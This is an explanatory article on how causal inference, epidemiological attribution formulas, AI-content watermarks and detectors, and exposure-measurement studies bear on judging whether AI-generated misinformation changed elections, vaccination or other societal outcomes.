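# Attributing societal outcomes to AI-generated content after the fact

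## What it means to say that AI-generated content caused an outcome

Attributing a societal outcome to AI-generated content means judging, after the fact, that the outcome would have been different without that content. The outcome might be an election result, a riot or a fall in vaccination. The content is text, images, audio or video that someone made or materially altered with a generative AI system. Journalists, courts, regulators and researchers all have to make such judgements. Most of the content at issue is misinformation, meaning false or misleading material, whether or not the people who spread it intended to deceive. Much of the evidence about its effects comes from misinformation that people made without AI, before generative systems were widely used.

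To say that a fake video changed an election is to compare that election with one that never happened, the same election without the video. Researchers call this imagined alternative the counterfactual. Because no one can observe it, examining the video or the vote count can't show that the video changed the election, though a fact-checker can show that the video is fake by examining it. Statisticians and epidemiologists have worked on the same problem for decades with drugs, cigarettes and radiation, and most of the concepts come from them.

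### Effects of causes and causes of effects

*The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) uses a headache example to show that data sufficient for choosing a treatment may not settle whether the treatment caused a recovery. Ann has a headache and is deciding whether to take an aspirin. In a large trial on people like her, 30% of those who took aspirin recovered, compared with 12% of those who did not, so taking it looks like a good idea. The trial results are all she needs to make that decision. If she then takes the aspirin and recovers, both facts are known, and only the relation between them is uncertain. However large the trial, its results can only place the probability that the aspirin caused her recovery between 60% and 100%.

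Statisticians distinguish questions about the effects of causes from questions about the causes of effects. Whether seeing a fabricated recording of a candidate makes people less likely to vote for that candidate is a question of the first kind, and it can be posed before an election. Once the candidate has lost, whether the recording caused the loss is a question of the second kind.

The underlying difficulty is what *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls the fundamental problem of causal inference. The effect of a treatment on one person is the difference between that person's response with it and without it, and nobody can observe both. Holland describes two ways around this. One is to assume that the thing under study behaves the same each time, as most people do when they turn a light switch on and off and compare the results. The other is to estimate the average effect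 across many people, instead of the effect on one, by comparing a group that received the treatment with a similar group that did not.

An experiment can estimate the average effect of AI-generated content on voters because there are millions of them, but each election happens only once. Concluding that the content changed an election's result therefore takes a further inference from its effect on voters.

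Courts distinguish between general causation (whether something can cause a harm) and specific causation (whether it did so in a particular case). *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) describes a suit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The plaintiffs had to show both. The court was willing to consider general causation only for the highest dose, and in the two test cases it found that the plaintiffs could not establish specific causation. Similarly, evidence that synthetic videos shifted opinions in a laboratory supports a general claim about what such videos can do, but it doesn't establish that one of them decided a particular referendum.

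A looser kind of question names no possible cause and asks only why, for example, vaccination fell in a district. In *Why Ask Why?*, Gelman and Imbens (2013) argue that such questions have no single well-defined answer, even with all possible data. They give the example of an unexpected cluster of cancers on a map. The explanation may be a carcinogen, a difference between the people who live there and people elsewhere, or chance, since anyone who looks at enough places will find a cluster in one of them. Gelman and Imbens treat the "why" question as a sign of a pattern that the existing model fails to explain, and they suggest turning it into "what if" questions about particular causes. The fall in vaccination could likewise be due to a false video, a closed clinic, or chance, since among several hundred districts vaccination will fall in some for no particular reason.

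Gelman and Imbens treat asking whether a named cause produced a past event as ordinary "what if" reasoning. Dawid and Musio argue that attribution in an individual case needs counterfactual assumptions that data can never fully check. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A good enough study can estimate how many people in a population acted because of some content, since that is a matter of averages, but averages can't settle whether one particular person did.

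### The chain from content to outcome

An attribution to AI-generated content has to establish five things:

1. Someone made the content with a generative AI system.
2. People encountered it.
3. It changed what some of them believed.
4. The change in belief changed what they did.
5. Those actions changed the aggregate outcome.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. A person may have made the faked photograph with ordinary editing software. Exposure strictly means that a person encountered the content, but a view count may include automated accounts or people who scrolled past. People who saw the photograph may have already believed the claim, or they may have changed their opinion of a candidate and still voted for that candidate.

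The last link, which people tend to neglect, is whether enough people changed their behavior to change the outcome. Suppose that a million supporters of a candidate see a fake recording, that 5% of them come to believe something false, and that one in five of those stays home on polling day as a result. The candidate has lost 10,000 votes. That changed the result if the candidate was defeated by 8,000 votes, but not if the margin was 50,000, even though the same number of people acted on a falsehood. It can therefore be true that the recording affected the election but false that it decided the election.

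The first link is that AI generated the content. If that link fails, the content may still have caused the outcome, and the harm is just as large, but the outcome cannot be attributed to AI.

### No such content, or the same content made without AI

A causal claim compares what happened with an alternative. Holland writes that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, even if the other cause is only "not that". Dawid and colleagues illustrate this with Ann again. If she had not taken two aspirins, she might have taken none, taken three, or gone to bed with a wet towel round her head, so "did the aspirin work?" has no precise meaning until someone specifies the alternative.

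The effect of AI-generated content is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that content. A public health agency wants to know this effect when a false claim about a vaccine circulates. Isolating AI's own contribution requires a different comparison, between what happened and what would have happened if people had made the content without AI.

The effect of the content can differ greatly from the effect of using AI to make it. If a party's staff would otherwise have written the same false story by hand and posted it to the same readers an hour later, the story may have done great harm, but AI contributed almost none of that harm. A voice clone good enough to fool a candidate's own supporters, however, may have no practical human-made equivalent, and then the two effects are about the same.

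To judge what AI contributed to an outcome, the useful comparison is with what the producers would have made without it, which might have been fewer posts, clumsier ones, or none in languages that nobody on the staff could write. If the comparison instead assumes the same words, timing and audience without AI, AI's contribution is close to zero by construction, since readers respond to what is on the screen. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI-written policy arguments shifted attitudes as effectively as human-written ones. If that holds for misinformation too, AI's contribution has to come mainly from quantity, cost, speed and targeting, and a test that compares one AI-written text with one human-written text will miss it.

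How much else to hold fixed is partly a choice. Dawid and Musio discuss American states that sued tobacco companies for the extra health costs caused by the companies' silence about the dangers of smoking. Had the companies spoken up, people would have smoked less and lived longer, and might have cost the health services more. The states' claim makes sense only if we imagine that people would have lived just as long but in better health. Choosing which facts carry over is, in Dawid and Musio's words, "a matter of imagination rather than science". Someone who asks what an election would have looked like without generative AI must likewise decide whether both sides lose their AI tools or only one. Data cannot settle that choice, so an attribution should state it.

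### Relative risk and the share of cases due to exposure

Epidemiologists use a small set of formulas to relate average effects, individual cases and population totals. The formulas can be illustrated with an invented town of 1,000 people, where 100 see a false post urging them to refuse a vaccine. Of those 100, 3% refuse, compared with 2% of the other 900. The percentages are assumed to be exact because a real study this small would have very little statistical power, the probability of detecting an effect that exists.

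| | People | Refused | Would have refused without the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the post | 100 | 3 | 2 |
| Did not see it | 900 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 21 | 20 |

The relative risk, RR, is the rate among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed:

RR = 3% / 2% = 1.5

For a person who saw the post and refused, the probability of necessity is the probability that this person would not have refused without it:

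PN = (RR − 1) / RR = 0.5 / 1.5 = 1/3

So each of the three exposed refusers has a one-in-three chance of having refused because of the post. A "more likely than not" test requires a chance above one in two, which means a relative risk above 2, so all three cases fail it.

The attributable fraction is the share of all cases in the population that would disappear if the exposure did. With p for the proportion of people exposed, here 0.1:

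AF = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1)) = 0.05 / 1.05 = 1/21

One of the 21 refusals is an excess case, meaning it would not have happened without the post. Nobody can tell which of the three people who saw the post and refused accounts for it. An investigator who judged those three cases separately would conclude each time that the post was probably not the cause, even though it caused one of them.

In a population of ten million with the same rates, a million people see the post, 210,000 of them refuse, and 10,000 of those refusals are excess, but still no single case passes the test. If the producers could have reached only 600,000 people without AI, using human-made posts that were just as persuasive, 6,000 of the excess refusals would have happened anyway, and AI added the other 4,000.

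### What the formulas assume

In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2000) prove that the expression for PN is exact under two conditions, which they say writers on attribution rarely state.

One condition is the absence of confounding, which means that the exposed and unexposed groups would have been equally likely to act if neither had been exposed. This is seldom true online. People see anti-vaccine posts largely because they follow accounts that publish them, and many followed those accounts because they already distrusted vaccines. Suppose that the 100 people who saw the post would have refused at a rate of 2.5% without it. The post then accounts for half a case instead of one, and its true relative risk is 1.2. If they would have refused at 3%, the post had no effect, but the raw figures would be the same.

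The population formula above, known as Levin's formula, can still be wrong after the relative risk is corrected. It is guaranteed to hold only without confounding, as *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* notes in a discussion of shift work. With an adjusted relative risk, Miettinen's formula is safer. It multiplies (RR − 1)/RR by the proportion of cases, rather than of people, who were exposed. For a relative risk of 1.2, Miettinen's formula gives the right answer of half a case in 21 (3/21 × 1/6 = 1/42), while Levin's gives 1/51.

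The other condition is that exposure never prevents the outcome. This is usually a fair assumption for a carcinogen, but it is much shakier for political content, since a crude fake may disgust some of the people it was meant to win over. In the town, the post might have persuaded three people to refuse and deterred two others who would otherwise have refused. The counts would be the same, 3 in 100 against an expected 2, yet the post would have caused all three refusals among the exposed. Without the assumption, one in three is only the lowest possible value for the probability of causation, and in this example the highest is 1. Dawid and Musio therefore warn that a relative risk below 2 does not show causation to be less likely than not.

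Further data can narrow the range. Suppose the post affects only the fifth of exposed people who had a prior grievance against the health service, and that 7% of them refuse after seeing it, when 2% would have refused without it. Their relative risk is 3.5 and the probability of necessity is at least 71%, so a case that fails the test for an average reader passes it for a reader known to belong to this group. Data on the steps between exposure and outcome can instead lower the top of the range. In an example that Dawid and colleagues build on the aspirin figures, the treatment works entirely through one intermediate step, which the trial records, and the range shrinks from 60–100% to 60–76%. Studies of whether a post changed beliefs can therefore lower the maximum probability that it caused a refusal, but under this analysis they cannot raise the minimum.

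Timing is a further complication. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) distinguishes excess cases, which would not have occurred within the study period without the exposure, from etiologic cases, in which the exposure played some part, if only by making the outcome happen sooner. In its example, soldiers exposed to radiation develop 24 leukaemias over 20 years, where 18 would have been expected. Perhaps the radiation caused only six of them. Or it may have brought all 24 forward by five years, so that six that would have occurred after the study period fell within it. The excess is six in both scenarios, but the radiation played a part in six cases in the first and 24 in the second, and the counts alone are not enough to determine which occurred. The attributable fraction, as computed above, covers only the excess.

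Elections have a fixed date, so if a fake recording persuades a voter in March but something else would have persuaded them by polling day, the recording has not changed their vote. Riots have no fixed date, so an AI-generated rumour that starts one on Thursday has arguably caused it, even if a human-made rumour would have started one on Saturday anyway. An attribution method that counts only outcomes that would never have happened otherwise would give the Thursday rumour no causal role.

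All these calculations also assume that content doesn't affect people who never saw it. Parikh and colleagues point out that AI breaks this assumption through interference, in which one person's exposure changes what happens to others, for instance because recommendation algorithms respond to what other users do. Ordinary conversation also causes interference. If two of the 18 refusers who never saw the post refused because a friend repeated its claim, then the rate without any influence from the post was 16 in 900, and the true excess in the town is a little over three cases. The formula still gives an excess of one because the counts it uses are the same as before.

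## Establishing that the content was made with AI

Showing that content was made with AI is often harder than showing that it is false. Of 112 fact checks that the British charity Full Fact published on suspected AI material between January 2025 and March 2026, only 33 stated without qualification that AI was involved. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) counts the kinds of evidence in these checks. Glitches, such as a soldier with three hands, appeared in 68 and watermarks in 36. Outside experts gave an opinion in 19, and in 11 the account behind the content admitted using AI. In 63 cases the fact-checkers relied on a detail that conflicted with verified facts, and in 60 they relied on the absence of any credible report of the supposed event.

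Those last two kinds of evidence can show that a picture is false, but they don't show that AI produced it.

### Watermarks and signed records

The strongest evidence is a watermark, a pattern that the AI tool hides in the content. In Google's SynthID system for images, one neural network slightly alters a finished picture and another detects the alteration. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this system on 10,000 pictures after changing them in 30 common ways. When set to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures, the detector found 99.98% of the marked ones. Changes that reduce image quality, such as compression, made almost no difference. When the researchers combined several changes at full strength, the detector found 98.06% of the marked pictures, compared with 56% for the best competing system.

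These are Google's tests of its own product, and they cover only still pictures, so they give no error rate for a video filmed off a screen or a voice clip played aloud and recorded again. They also measure the effect of everyday changes, not deliberate attacks. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and try to make the mark hard to remove or forge. Even at a 0.1% false positive rate, a platform that scanned a billion unmarked pictures would wrongly flag a million.

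The alternative to a watermark is a signed record attached to the file, under a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The record can list who made the file, which tool they used, and what edits followed. It usually carries more detail than a watermark but is easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the things that can destroy it, which is why the company now uses both watermarks and signed records.

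Coverage has grown quickly. Google had put SynthID marks on more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026 (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*). OpenAI adopted the system for images that month and for audio in July. But many image generators add no such marks, and The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* notes that their makers often have little incentive to do so. So although a mark is good evidence of AI origin, the lack of one is very weak evidence against it. OpenAI's public checking tool gives no result either way when it finds nothing. Coverage is probably worst for deliberate disinformation, because people who want to deceive can pick a tool that leaves no mark.

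Text watermarks are newer and weaker. The European Union's AI Act has required providers to make generated content detectable since August 2, 2026, and Anthropic marks the text of Claude models launched in the EU after that date. A text watermark typically works by nudging the model's choice among suitable words, so that a long enough passage contains a statistical pattern. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), the mark may disappear if the text is too short, heavily rewritten or mixed with other writing. This limits the method's use in investigating an election or a riot, where much of the text at issue is short posts.

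### Detectors, experts and disclosure

If content has no mark, an investigator can run a detector, a program trained on examples to tell AI output from human work. One way to measure a text detector's false alarms is to run it on documents from before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) applies a statistical estimator to individual summaries of government-funded research in Japan. The estimator rated 13.7% of summaries from fiscal year 2022, which began eight months before ChatGPT's release, as at least half AI-written, compared with 37.3% of those from 2026. The increase is probably real, since a second detector showed the same trend. But if the false-alarm rate stayed the same, up to about a quarter of the flagged summaries from 2026 were false alarms.

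AI-generated images have become harder to identify by eye as image generators have improved. Glitches are still the most common evidence in Full Fact's work, but they appear less often than before. Audio is the hardest case, because experts often can't reach a firm conclusion and the clip may have been recorded by a skilled impersonator instead of generated with AI.

Disclosure depends on the maker's honesty. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports that 69% of the 164 AI-assisted American political advertisements the project had identified by September carried no AI disclaimer. The true share without a disclaimer is probably higher, because the project found some of the advertisements by searching for disclaimers.

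### What detector errors do to an estimated effect

Detector errors also distort estimates of the content's effects. Suppose a researcher runs a detector on the feeds of 10,000 people to separate those who saw AI-generated posts from those who did not, then compares the two groups. Only 2% of the people were actually exposed. The detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning it flags 90% of the exposed, and 95% specificity, meaning it clears 95% of the others.

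| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not exposed | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flagged people, or 27%, were exposed. The detector is right about most people, but there are so many unexposed people that a small error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones.

Suppose that 5% of exposed people refuse a vaccine, compared with 2% of unexposed people. Among the people flagged as exposed, the expected number of refusals is 9 from those who were exposed and 9.8 from those who weren't, a rate of 2.8%. The rate among unflagged people is 2.0%. The researcher therefore sees a difference of 0.8 percentage points, about 27% of the real difference of three points. The relative risk falls from 2.5 to 1.4, well below the "more likely than not" threshold of 2.

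The estimated number of excess refusals is much less distorted. The true excess is six (3% of 200), and the flawed data give about 5.4 (0.8% of 670), because the detector raises the count of exposed people but lowers the apparent effect on each.

All this assumes that the detector's errors are unrelated to the outcome. If it tends to misclassify crude human-made anti-vaccine memes as AI output, many of the people it wrongly flags will already have distrusted vaccines, and the measured difference may be too large instead of too small.

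Specificity matters most when exposure is rare. At 99.9% specificity, with everything else unchanged, about 95% of flagged people would have been exposed. But a detector's published error rate usually applies to single items, and people see many. If a detector wrongly flags one post in a thousand, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag 5% of people after about fifty posts each and 63% after a thousand.

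A researcher who knows the error rates can correct the total with a formula called the Rogan–Gladen adjustment:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.02

This adjustment recovers the 2% but doesn't identify which of the 670 people make up that share. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) uses it to estimate how much of the text in scientific preprints is AI-generated, taking the false-alarm rate from older papers.

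### Estimating AI text across a whole corpus

Researchers can estimate how common AI-assisted writing is in a large body of text without judging any single document. One method looks for excess vocabulary, much as epidemiologists look for excess deaths in a pandemic. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, applied it to 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024:

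1. For each word, they computed the share of each year's abstracts that contained it.
2. They extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024, which gave the share to expect without AI.
3. They subtracted the expected share from the observed one.
4. From the words with a large excess they kept those of style, such as "delves", and dropped those of content, such as "covid".
5. They repeated the subtraction for groups of style words, counting every abstract that contained at least one.

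The word "potential" alone had an excess of 5.2 percentage points. A group of 291 rare words gave 13.6 points and a separate group of ten common words gave 13.4, so the researchers concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts. This is a minimum because some AI-assisted abstracts contain none of the chosen words.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, turned the minimum into an estimate. Let *h* be the share of human-written texts that contain a word, *a* the share of AI-assisted texts that contain it, *o* the share observed in the whole corpus, and β the proportion of texts that are AI-assisted. Then

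o = (1 − β)h + βa, so β = (o − h) / (a − h)

We can't observe *a*, the share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain a given word, but it can't exceed 1. The share of all abstracts that are AI-assisted, β, is therefore at least (o − h)/(1 − h), where o is the observed share of abstracts containing the word and h is the share expected without AI. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%. Subtraction gives 17%, while the formula gives 0.17/0.67, or 25%, because it accounts for AI-assisted abstracts that would have contained the word anyway. With a large enough group of words, nearly every AI-assisted text contains at least one, so *a* is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the true value.

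By this method, 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of AI assistance in December 2025. The same method gives a figure of 31% for 2024 abstracts, more than twice the earlier minimum.

The estimate depends on the expected share *h*, which becomes harder to guess each year after 2022. Some people may have picked up words from AI prose, and others may now avoid them. Control words offer a partial check. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) tests "red", "blue" and "yellow", which language models have no obvious reason to favour, and finds a surplus equal to 0.6% of 2024 papers, compared with 5.9% and 7.8% for two groups of marker words. Ordinary drift in vocabulary therefore seems to explain only a small part of the excess.

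The other main method treats a corpus as a mixture of human and AI sentences. Researchers take text that people wrote before ChatGPT, have a language model rewrite it or produce something comparable, and measure how often each word occurs in the two sets. For each sentence *s* in the new corpus they then calculate its probability under the human word frequencies, P_H(s), and under the AI ones, P_A(s). The estimate is the AI share α that makes the whole corpus most probable, which means the α that maximizes

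Σ log[(1 − α)P_H(s) + αP_A(s)]

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to text from January 2022 to September 2024. By the end of that period, the AI share was about 18% for complaints to the American consumer finance regulator, 24% for corporate press releases on one major platform and 14% for United Nations press releases. On text from before ChatGPT, the method gave 1.5% for complaints and 2–3% for press releases, which indicates the size of its false-positive error. Growth slowed after late 2023, either because adoption levelled off or because newer models produce text that is harder to detect.

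The weak point of mixture studies is their AI sample, since real users may choose other models and prompts. Holzwarth and colleagues note that two such studies of the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 estimated 35% and 18%. Liang's figures are also shares of text, whereas the 89% figure counts any paper with some AI help, so they can't be compared directly.

Both methods work better on scientific abstracts and press releases than on false posts, because the vocabulary of false posts changes with the news. Neither method estimates how much difference AI made. For example, a scientist who asked a chatbot to polish an abstract would probably have published the paper anyway.

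### How much misinformation is AI-made

Researchers studying misinformation have mostly counted items that someone had already identified as false. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) examined 82,076 misleading posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025 and classed 6,024 of them (7.3%) as AI-generated. Each post had a Community Note, a correction written by users, that raters with differing views had found helpful. The study used a language model to classify posts from the text of the notes, not the posts themselves, and counted a post as AI-generated if a note described it that way.

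The 7.3% is therefore the share of successfully noted posts that note-writers recognized as AI. It could be too low, because people seldom recognize AI-written text. About 87% of the AI posts contained an image, video or animation, compared with 70% of the others, and part of that gap may exist because users recognize AI pictures more easily than AI text. The 7.3% could also be too high, if fake pictures are easier to debunk than misleading arguments and so receive successful notes more often.

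Full Fact's figures are higher and more recent. Confirmed or suspected AI material accounted for 24% of its fact checks from January 2025 to March 2026; the figure would have been 8% a year earlier. Full Fact chooses claims for their reach, public interest and potential harm, and does not publish every inconclusive investigation. The increase probably reflects a real rise in AI-made falsehoods, but growing editorial interest and better detection tools could have contributed. Neither study measures AI's share of all misinformation, or of the misinformation that people saw.

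### Authentic material called fake

The reverse error is to call authentic material AI-generated. If 2% of posts are AI-made, the detector in the example above will be wrong about 73% of the posts it flags. Watermarks can also mislead. SynthID marks pictures that AI tools have altered as well as those they have created, and Anthropic warns that its text mark may appear when Claude has only proofread or translated a person's writing. Someone could also forge a watermark on a real photograph to discredit it. Gowal and colleagues suggest guarding against this by also checking the picture against a stored record of the AI tool's output.

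People also claim that content is AI-generated without using a detector. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally in Detroit was AI-generated, although many people had filmed the same crowd. Legal scholars call the advantage speakers gain from such denials the "liar's dividend". If voters dismiss a genuine recording because they know AI could have faked it, AI has affected the outcome without any AI-generated content being involved. A study limited to such content will miss this effect.

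## Tracking who saw the content

Once investigators know that content is false or AI-made, they need to know who encountered it. The attributable fraction and any estimate of how many votes or vaccinations a post changed both depend on the proportion of people exposed. News reports usually give a view count instead. In 2020, for example, the *New York Times* reported that a deceptively edited video of Joe Biden had more than 17 million views. That figure doesn't show how many people watched the video, for how long, or what else they saw that week.

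### The instruments

Researchers mainly use six instruments to measure exposure, and each misses something.

| Instrument | What it records | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Browser-tracking panel | The web addresses that volunteers visit, and when | Posts inside apps and feeds; people who refuse tracking |
| Platform logs | The posts that appeared on each user's screen | Other platforms and offline talk; most researchers have no access |
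| Donated data | Account histories or chats that volunteers hand over | People who decline; chats that volunteers hold back |
| Phone screenshots | A picture of the screen every few seconds, in any app | People unwilling to accept such close observation, which keeps samples small |
| Message tipline | Suspicious messages that chat users forward to fact-checkers | Messages that nobody doubted; the number of people who received each one |
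| Survey recall | What people say they remember seeing | Whatever they forgot or didn't notice |

Survey recall is the cheapest of these and probably the least reliable. After the 2016 American election, the economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow showed people false headlines that had circulated during the campaign, mixed with false headlines invented for the study. About 15% recalled seeing the headlines that had circulated, and about 14% recalled seeing the invented ones. Taken at face value, the 15% figure would greatly overstate exposure.

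View counts have a different problem, because one person can account for many views. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* compares two company figures for the Russian campaign of 2016. Facebook said that 126 million users could have seen the campaign's posts over two years, a figure that includes people who may have seen none of them. Twitter reported 288 million views of the campaign's tweets in two and a half months, with some people counted many times.

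Likes and shares measure exposure even less well, since most people read without reacting. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, cite an American study of clicks on Facebook links. Among links that users had publicly shared at least 100 times, 7.0% of clicks went to fake news sites, compared with 2.5% in representative data. A researcher who had only the widely shared links would have overestimated fake news sites' share of clicks almost threefold.

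Browser tracking can confirm that someone visited a page, but not that they read it carefully or believed it. In tracking data from 2016, people spent an average of 64 seconds on articles from untrustworthy sites and 42 seconds on articles from ordinary news sites, so they evidently didn't close the pages at once.

### Low averages and heavy users

Those timings come from *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election*, by Guess, Nyhan and Reifler. They combined survey answers with the browsing records of 2,525 Americans from October 7 to November 14, 2016, and checked the records against a list of 490 untrustworthy sites. An estimated 44.3% of adults visited at least one article on such a site. These articles made up 5.9% of the average person's online news reading.

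The 20% of people with the most conservative news diets made 62% of visits to untrustworthy sites. The most conservative half of that group read an average of 91 articles from untrustworthy conservative sites in just over five weeks.

The pattern was more extreme on Twitter. In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) matched a panel of 16,442 accounts to voter registration records. They couldn't see which tweets appeared on each person's screen, so they sampled tweets from the accounts each person followed and treated these as potential exposures. Fake news sources supplied 5.0% of the political links in these feeds combined, and 1% of the panel received 80% of the fake news links.

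That 80% probably overstates how concentrated the reading was. The typical account in the top group had almost 4,700 political links a day in its feed, compared with 49 for the typical panel member, and nobody reads that many. Grinberg and colleagues also think many of these accounts were partly automated. For the other 99% of the panel, they estimated 204 potential exposures per person to fake news sources in the last month of the campaign. If people saw 5% of what was in their feeds, that comes to about ten actual exposures each.

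Platform logs remove some of this guesswork. In *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta on aggregated data for 208 million American Facebook users around the 2020 election. For each political news link, they could distinguish the people who could have seen it from those whose feeds displayed it and those who clicked or reacted. As Iyer (2023) notes in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, posts with political news links made up only 3.9% of what users saw. Misinformation was a fraction of that, and 97% of the links rated false had a mainly conservative audience, according to Northeastern Global News' *Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says*.

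A follow-up, *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), covers posts of every kind, including text, pictures and video. It estimates that about 1% of users did most of the resharing of posts that fact-checkers had rated false. Millions of other people saw the posts as a result. This concentration differs from the one on Twitter because it concerns who spread the posts.

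Consumption of vaccine-sceptical content was also concentrated in a small group. Budak and colleagues cite research that found less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of it between 2016 and 2019.

Effects are hardest to measure in heavy users because of confounding. In 2016, 57% of Trump supporters visited an untrustworthy conservative site, compared with 28% of Clinton supporters, and most of those Trump supporters would presumably have voted for Trump anyway. But the other four-fifths of the public still made 38% of the visits to untrustworthy sites, and probably included more people with unsettled views.

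### How the denominator changes the figure

The lowest well-known figure for exposure comes from *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (Allen, Howland and colleagues, 2020), which combined panels that tracked television, desktop and mobile use from January 2016 to December 2018. Americans spent 0.15% of their media time on fake news sites, or about 41 seconds a day. Dividing those 41 seconds by other totals in the study gives very different percentages.

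| Compared with | Minutes per person per day | Fake news as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All media | 460 | 0.15% |
| All online media | 227 | 0.3% |
| All news, including television | 64 | 1% |
| Online news | 9.7 | 7% |

The 5.9% from browser tracking is a share of online news reading, so the comparable figure is the 7% in the last row. The two match only roughly because the studies used different site lists, and one counted articles while the other counted minutes. Most of the gap between the 5.9% and Allen's 0.15%, which is about forty times smaller, comes from their different denominators.

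Estimates of exposure also depend on how researchers average the data. In the Twitter study, fake news sources made up 5.0% of political links when the researchers pooled all the feeds, but only 1.18% of the average person's feed once they excluded the most extreme accounts. The pooled figure describes the content in circulation, while the individual average is closer to an ordinary user's experience.

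The share of a person's media diet helps in judging how much other information competed with the false material. Calculating an attributable fraction requires the proportion of people exposed, which was 44.3% for untrustworthy sites in 2016. The 0.15% figure would be wrong here because it is a share of time. But someone who opened one article counts the same in the 44.3% as someone who read 91, so an investigator would also want the relative risk at each level of exposure.

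Attributing an outcome to one post requires an even narrower figure than these percentages, such as the number of people who saw a specific fake recording in the two days before a vote.

### How the definition changes it

Most of these studies classify publishers, because nobody can fact-check every item that thousands of people see. The choice of publisher list has a large effect on the results. *Selective Exposure to Misinformation* (Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, 2018), an earlier version of the browser-tracking study, used a narrower set of sites and found that about one in four Americans had visited one. With the longer list, the figure rose to 44.3%.

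Using a list of publishers to identify misinformation can misclassify accurate articles on bad sites and miss false claims on good sites or in posts that link to no site. In the Facebook logs, fact-checkers had rated about 114,000 widely reshared posts false, but only 16,000 of them, or 14%, came from or linked to a source with a record of false posts. Ordinary users had started 89% of the 114,000, mostly without linking to anything. The 114,000 is an undercount of false posts, because about 12 million other widely reshared posts had no rating.

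Counts of visits to fake news sites also miss misleading political advertisements. *Citizens Versus the Internet* treats figures based on these sites as a lower bound on exposure to misleading material. It cites a fact-checkers' sample from the British election of December 2019, in which 88% of the Conservative Party's Facebook advertisements were misleading, compared with about 7% of Labour's.

This makes changes over time hard to interpret. *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election* (Moore, Dahlke and Hancock, 2023) repeated the 2016 browser study with 1,151 adults. It used a list of 1,796 sites and added data from phones. Both should have raised the share of Americans found to have visited an untrustworthy site, but that share fell to 26.2%. Visits to such sites had almost certainly become less common, but exposure to misinformation as a whole may have fallen less, or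 not at all, if people were seeing more of it in posts and videos that browser tracking doesn't record.

Platform policy can also change exposure within weeks. On Facebook, daily views of widely reshared false posts fell from about 50 million in July 2020 to nearly zero just before the election, then jumped the day after it. González-Bailón and colleagues think tighter moderation most likely explains the fall, though they had no full record of what Facebook did. An average for 2020 would therefore be a poor estimate of exposure in any particular week, and a worse one for a year with looser rules.

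### Exposure to AI-generated content

The large exposure studies cover 2016 to early 2021, before generative AI was in wide use, and their methods don't transfer easily to AI-generated content. A list of publishers can't identify such content, because the same account may post both real and synthetic photographs. Researchers have to classify each item, which introduces detector errors, and they need to see the item itself because a web address is often not enough.

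Data donation avoids part of this problem. In 2024, Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard reported an early result in *Nature* from WhatsApp messages donated by several hundred people in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. They examined nearly 2,000 messages that WhatsApp had labelled as forwarded many times and found AI-generated content in about 1%. The messages date from 2023, when image and video generators were much worse, so the figure is best treated as a baseline. It also covers only viral messages and includes AI content that was not misleading.

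Researchers can also audit a platform by creating accounts and recording what the platform shows those accounts. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, an audit from before the AI boom, used automated Twitter accounts that each began by following one news source. Almost 15% of the links shown to the most right-wing group came from low-credibility sources, more than for any other group. But each group had only three accounts, and the right-wing ones had started by following Breitbart News. An audit shows what a platform offers to an account with a certain history, but researchers still need to know how many real people have similar histories.

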